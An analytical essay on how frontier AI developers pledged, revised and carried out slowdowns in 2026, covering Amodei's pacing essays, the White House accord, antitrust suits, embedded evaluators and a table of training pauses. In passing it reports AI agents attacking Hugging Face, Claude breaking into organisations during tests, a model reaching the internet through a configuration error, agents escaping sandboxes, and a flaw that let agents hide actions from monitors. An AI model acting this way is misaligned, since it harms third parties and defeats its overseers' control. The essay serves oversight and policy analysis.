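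Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed lines, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that raised alarm. Other critics objected that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. The new version no longer applies when rivals are close behind, which is when a pledge to pause matters most.

The revision shows how little the original pledge bound Anthropic. Like Elster's constitution-makers, the company could rewrite its own policy, and it needed only its board's approval. Rivals and governments now have reason to expect that it could rewrite the current policy too. The revision does not show that Anthropic was insincere, since a trustworthy player may also race if it distrusts its rivals.

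It is also unclear when the remaining promise would apply. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the AI race, but he meant mainly its business. A company can lead in sales without having a model much more capable than anyone else's. Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

### The July letter and the September essay

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

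The statement is not binding, and its signatories disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, mainly wanted to build shared awareness that companies needed to coordinate. Such awareness could matter in an assurance game. But signing required little, so an employee of a company that intended to race regardless could also have signed.

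In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

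Anthropic committed to only one of the essay's three steps, admitting outside evaluators. Amodei also said that democratic countries could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's.

Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the heads of three rival companies responded within nine hours. Musk posted "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Altman made the only specific promise, which was to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust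 exemption before addressing safety.

The speed limits Amodei proposed would be hard to verify. He compared them to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

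The newspaper's columnist also sees a tension in asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead by controlling chip exports. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a rival that is far behind is less willing to hold back, so export controls might make a Chinese slowdown less likely, even as they gave American companies more room to slow down.

### Evaluators inside the company

By mid-October Anthropic had begun to carry out its commitment. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it could require narrow redactions, which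 METR could dispute in public.

The other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The details that would help a competitor may also be the ones that show whether a model is dangerous.

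Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. One of these, METR, has no regulator backing it, unlike the nuclear industry's INPO. It can publish a critical report but cannot stop a training run. METR makes a broken promise more likely to become public, but that helps only if customers, rivals or governments would then act.

In November, Amodei called for a law that would make evaluators compulsory, require risk assessments and testing, set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. Under such a law, companies would not have to trust their competitors' promises, at least within the United States.

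### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

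The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

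Like the commitments of 2023, the accord focuses on checks rather than pauses. It says companies will fix any problems they find, but it sets no threshold at which they must delay a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while their auditors looked for quite different things. However, the accord improves on the earlier commitments by requiring someone outside the company to check its controls.

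Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments that the public could verify, but the accord does not require the auditors to publish. The government has also not released a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, which it went over with the leading developers in August, Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore can't check whether developers comply with it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

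The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that turning its provisions into law may make sense one day, but it does not call for this now, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Early in October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who are to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities.

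### When an agreement to slow down breaks the law

American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A company may restrain itself on its own by releasing fewer or weaker products, but if it agrees with its rivals that all of them will do so, customers can sue for three times their losses.

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the executives' public replies amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They also cite the July letter as evidence, because it mentions the pressure on companies not to slow down unilaterally (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs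 do not object either to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety defence. A society of engineers had argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

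The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Courts do not usually infer one just because rivals behave alike. "Dario is right" contains no detail about how much xAI would slow down or when. The legal risk depends on what the companies do next.

| Step | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Very low |
| Several companies separately admit evaluators | Low |
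| Companies share safety research or set testing standards | Moderate, depending on the effect on competition |
| Companies agree on a maximum rate of progress | High without a law that permits it |

The law also complicates Osgood's GRIT, even though GRIT requires no agreement in advance. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated openly inviting competitors to compete less as a violation in itself. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for signaling on a call with investors that it would compete less hard on price if its only rival did the same. A court may see an AI developer's promise to slow down if others do as similar, even though its purpose is different.

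Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that regular meetings among the accord's signatories may themselves raise antitrust concerns. Officials can promise not to prosecute, but private plaintiffs could still sue, so companies that wanted to agree on a limit to the pace of AI development would need an act of Congress to protect them.

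However, antitrust law does not explain why most of these promises are weak, since it does not stop a company from setting itself a firm threshold, publishing it and letting outsiders check its compliance. Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause because it feared falling behind, and an antitrust exemption would ease that fear only if its competitors, including those in China, then agreed to slow down too.

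### Who would gain from a slower race?

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect themselves from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies this to pacing, arguing that established companies can easily afford evaluators and audits, but that requiring them would crush new companies.

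The strength of this objection depends on who has to comply. An audit that cost $20 million a year would take a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget, but a very small share of the budget of a company the size of Anthropic. However, Amodei proposes regulating frontier companies, and a start-up with that budget could not afford to train a frontier model. The objection would be much stronger if the rules also covered smaller developers or the free release of model weights.

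A slowdown could also protect the leaders from each other. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. If everyone slowed down by the same proportion, whoever was ahead would stay ahead, and Karpf argues that the company in the lead should not set the pace. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, the others could catch up, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, and the leader would lose by the arrangement it had proposed.

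The American Conservative also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It says that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, and that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties are a good reason for someone other than the company to choose the evaluators, though they do not show that an evaluator has hidden anything.

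On the day the essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their proposal was just a bid for regulatory capture. This test is useful, but a refusal would be hard to interpret. A company that slowed down alone would be giving something up with no protection from competitors, which would count against the charge. A company that refused might be seeking protection, or it might sincerely want a slowdown but fear being the only one to slow down.

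## What AI developers have held back in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some training in the summer of 2026, before Sacks issued his challenge that September, and each stopped more work in the autumn. Developers had delayed releasing finished models over safety worries since 2019, but interrupting training was new.

| Date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
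| February–November 2019 | Release of OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Release of smaller versions | Fear of misuse |
| 2022–23 | Release of the first Claude, for about six months | Anthropic's research | Doubts about its safety |
| February 2025 | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for about a week | Testing | Fear that it could help make biological weapons |
| February–June 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos | Use by Anthropic and selected organisations | Its skill at hacking |
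| Summer 2026 | Some of Anthropic's hacking tests and riskier training | Product releases | Break-ins during tests |
| August 2026 | Some of OpenAI's training, for two weeks or more | Smaller training runs and products | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's skill at hacking |
| 20 September–1 October 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Tests of its defences | A model reached the internet |
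| From 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| November 2026–January 2027 or later | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Two model releases on 9 November | No incident, according to Anthropic |

The table leaves out delays with no stated safety reason. In 2024 Amodei said Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had expected to release that year, would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked the delay to disappointing progress across the industry. A company that holds back a weak model gives up little, and it may be tempted to call the delay a safety measure.

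OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The case is hard to classify because this behaviour is dangerous but also makes for a poor product, since few customers want software that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

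### Finished models kept from the public

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in stages. In August two recent graduates published a model as large as the full GPT-2, built with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company had no product to sell at the time, so waiting cost it little revenue.

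The first Claude is a better example of a costly delay. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic had held the model back for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and quickly became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic had nevertheless caught up commercially by 2026.

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei was then closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and suggested that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Amodei called the delay painful. It is not known how long he would have waited if the tests had gone badly.

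In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public and limited access to selected organisations. An unauthorised group gained access the same day, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

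If his estimate is right, this was one of the largest sacrifices in the table. However, Anthropic kept Mythos for its own use, so it gave up sales but not the model's potential help with research. Withholding a release also does not reassure a rival that worries about hidden progress in the laboratory.

### Pauses after something went wrong

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs. It found that Claude had broken into three organisations, KTVU reports. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking tests and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

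Early in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. In its first pause, it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* reported that Altman said releasing the model safely would take "a little longer".

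On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though in the announcement it named the Hugging Face attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

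Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, and noted that its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. OpenAI had therefore set a written threshold before actually stopping training, a sequence missing from the record of earlier promises. But the stop was short, as OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

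OpenAI also made future pauses more automatic. Under its new procedures, monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run. This rule gives managers less room to weigh each stop against a deadline.

The next incident came on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used.

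Pauses like these are weak evidence of how a company would treat a danger that everyone shares. After a break-in, the company responsible faces angry victims, possible lawsuits and questions from Congress, whatever its competitors are doing. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Such harm to the developer itself, like the liability in Tan's model, gives it a reason to stop even if its rival carries on.

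### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's second essay

Anthropic says its autumn delay was different because no incident prompted it. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In his 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

Anthropic postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches reports that the pause on releases will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

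"Proactive" is a fair description of the delay if no incident prompted it. But the decision followed a summer in which Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations, and its customers, investors and regulators knew about the break-ins. It is therefore easier to accept that the delay was not an emergency stop than that it was free of outside pressure.

Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread in what he calls a "race to the top". When somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

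Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's practices are inadequate, because rivals then copy both its practices and its speed. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

Amodei does not think setting an example is enough. Competition can also push companies to cut corners, and he warns against relying on self-regulation as "a complete solution". He therefore wants a law that would, among other things, limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI.

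Companies already use their models to write code and prepare data for the next generation. Amodei calls the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, full recursive self-improvement. He says that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should attempt it.

To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The law would set the period at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod slowing the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has started with an experimental 14-day wait, which exempts research on safety, alignment and security.

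### How much difference a wait would make

During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets the company back by about 2.3 days. The table extends this calculation.

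| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent faster | 2.3 days lost | 10 days lost | 15 days lost |
| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

A fixed wait therefore slows a company more as its models get better at research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow development. For now, a 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back very little. The main benefit may be the chance to study a new model before it starts to shape the next one.

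In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control, and generously assumes that it makes no progress during each wait. The rule would then postpone disaster by 84 days. If the previous model could do half as much work as the new one during the waits, the delay would be only 42 days.

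Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. His principle is strongest if Anthropic's own models are the main danger. If another company would soon build something equally dangerous, stopping alone would give the world less time than his calculation suggests.

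Anthropic's lobbying has been inconsistent, which makes it harder to judge how much the company wants such a law. Tech Trenches reports that in October the company was promoting a draft bill much weaker than what the essay proposed. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

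The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety, but the essay says states should generally be free to go further than federal law. Soon after the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy official promised to revise that part. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have thought a weaker bill had a better chance of passing.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. Before a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over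 its future (quoted in News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI would decide when a model had reached it by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave the next two words in a text chances of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if it had been choosing each time between four equally likely words.

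An agreed number would help rivals see where the danger began, and knowing this made a large difference to the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But perplexity may not be the right number. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the agreed threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

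OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. It argued that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories met comparable standards. Common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind. A player in an assurance game reasons this way, but the statement did not commit OpenAI to a new pause.

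### What the other developers did meanwhile

Most other developers kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, published a model in September that anyone could download. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Meta is a partial exception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security, but he implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

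Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for pacing and two days after OpenAI stopped training. Anthropic was probably not taking advantage of the pause, because OpenAI had not yet announced it. Companies also prepare releases months in advance, so a launch during a rival's pause does not show that the pause encouraged it. A company bringing a training run forward would be better evidence, but outsiders cannot see that.

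Rivals also had little chance to hold back in return. OpenAI announced its two-week August pause only once it was over. It disclosed its 11-day September pause several days after it began, so a competitor that wanted to match it would have had less than a week to decide and act. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, about three weeks after it did. Anthropic's delay was easier to match, since its prospectus disclosed it in October and the company expected it to last until at least January. No competitor publicly matched it, although Google, at least, might have been unable to change releases that were nearly complete.

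### Did Anthropic really delay anything?

Critics of Anthropic's delay have raised three objections. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so anyone who doubts the delay must rely on the company's documents. METR's staff, who work inside Anthropic, might be able to compare the January start with earlier plans, but the company offered no such confirmation when it announced the delay.

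Anthropic still probably did not invent the delay. It had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus of 26 October, and a false statement there could expose it to lawsuits. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that something in the schedule changed. But the prospectus does not rule out that the run would have been late anyway, for example because the chips or data were not ready, and that Anthropic used the time for security.

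Another objection is that Anthropic presented old news as a new sacrifice. Its prospectus had already described the delay to investors as a risk. After its shares had gone on sale, the company presented the same delay as an example of leadership on safety. This is a reasonable complaint about publicity, but it does not make the delay less real. If anything, the prospectus is better evidence of the delay than the later publicity, because a company selling shares has little to gain from inventing a reason it might fall behind.

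According to the prospectus, Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights from theft, whereas the essay gives alignment as a second purpose. Stolen weights could be dangerous to everyone, but the theft would also give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable property, so the delay was partly an ordinary business precaution.

The third objection is that Anthropic kept releasing new models. It released Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, the Washington Post made a similar point, that both leading companies had kept releasing advanced models while calling for a slower pace.

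Those releases are compatible with a delay in pretraining, because pretraining affects products that would go on sale months later. But they mean that any such delay cost Anthropic no sales before its share offering. The more recent hold on general releases could affect revenue much sooner if it lasts.

Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. By delaying six weeks, Anthropic would lose half of a three-month lead, or about an eighth of a one-year lead. The estimate also assumes that the whole company falls six weeks behind, but its staff could keep improving existing models.

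Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, WPXI reported, but the rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay had cost the company money. Investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes.

### What the pauses cost

| Case | Cost, as far as is known | Who could check | What rivals did |
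|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Little lost revenue | Anyone could see that it was missing | Two graduates built an equivalent |
| First Claude | A six-month later start in the market | Only Anthropic | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a week | Only Anthropic | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Anyone could see the limited release, but not the lead | No known matching step |
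| Anthropic's summer halt | Unknown | Mainly Anthropic | OpenAI paused too, for its own reasons |
| OpenAI in August | "Great cost", and 20 per cent more computing for parts of training | Mainly OpenAI | xAI and DeepSeek released models |
| OpenAI in September | 11 days of training | Mainly OpenAI | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Lost sales, without a figure | Anyone could see that it was not on sale | Google released Gemini 4 models |
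| Anthropic's autumn delay | At least six weeks, and possibly revenue | Anthropic, and perhaps METR | Google released Gemini 4 models |

The companies have supplied most of these figures themselves, and they have reasons to make their sacrifices sound large. OpenAI's Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The extra computing may eventually cost more than the pauses, because it will continue. If the 20 per cent applied to $500 million of training, it would add $100 million.

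These cases are good evidence that the leading developers will sometimes give something up. They lost weeks of training and, for some models, months of sales while competitors remained free to continue. But each company chose how much to give up and could reverse its decision at any time, and none is known to have let a competitor take a lasting lead for the sake of safety. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if Anthropic extended its delay in January after a competitor had overtaken it.

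The delays have also been small compared with the speed of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, Anthropic could stop all progress for six weeks and still advance as far in a year as it would have in 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

### How much safety the time bought

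A pause makes a technology safer only if the developer uses the time well. Anthropic says its delay helped it move staff to security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many the company would have fixed anyway. It also doesn't indicate whether the next model will be better aligned, which was the delay's other purpose.

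OpenAI's September pause left more evidence. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and testing, and the results of its agents' attempts to escape. One flaw the agents found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions, so outsiders can confirm at least one useful result.

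They can confirm much less about OpenAI's own systems. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

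OpenAI's first pause suggests that the length of a delay is a poor measure of safety. The company spent two weeks in August strengthening its research environments and expanding its monitoring, and restarted its largest run at the end of the month. Just over three weeks later, a model in one of those environments reached the internet.
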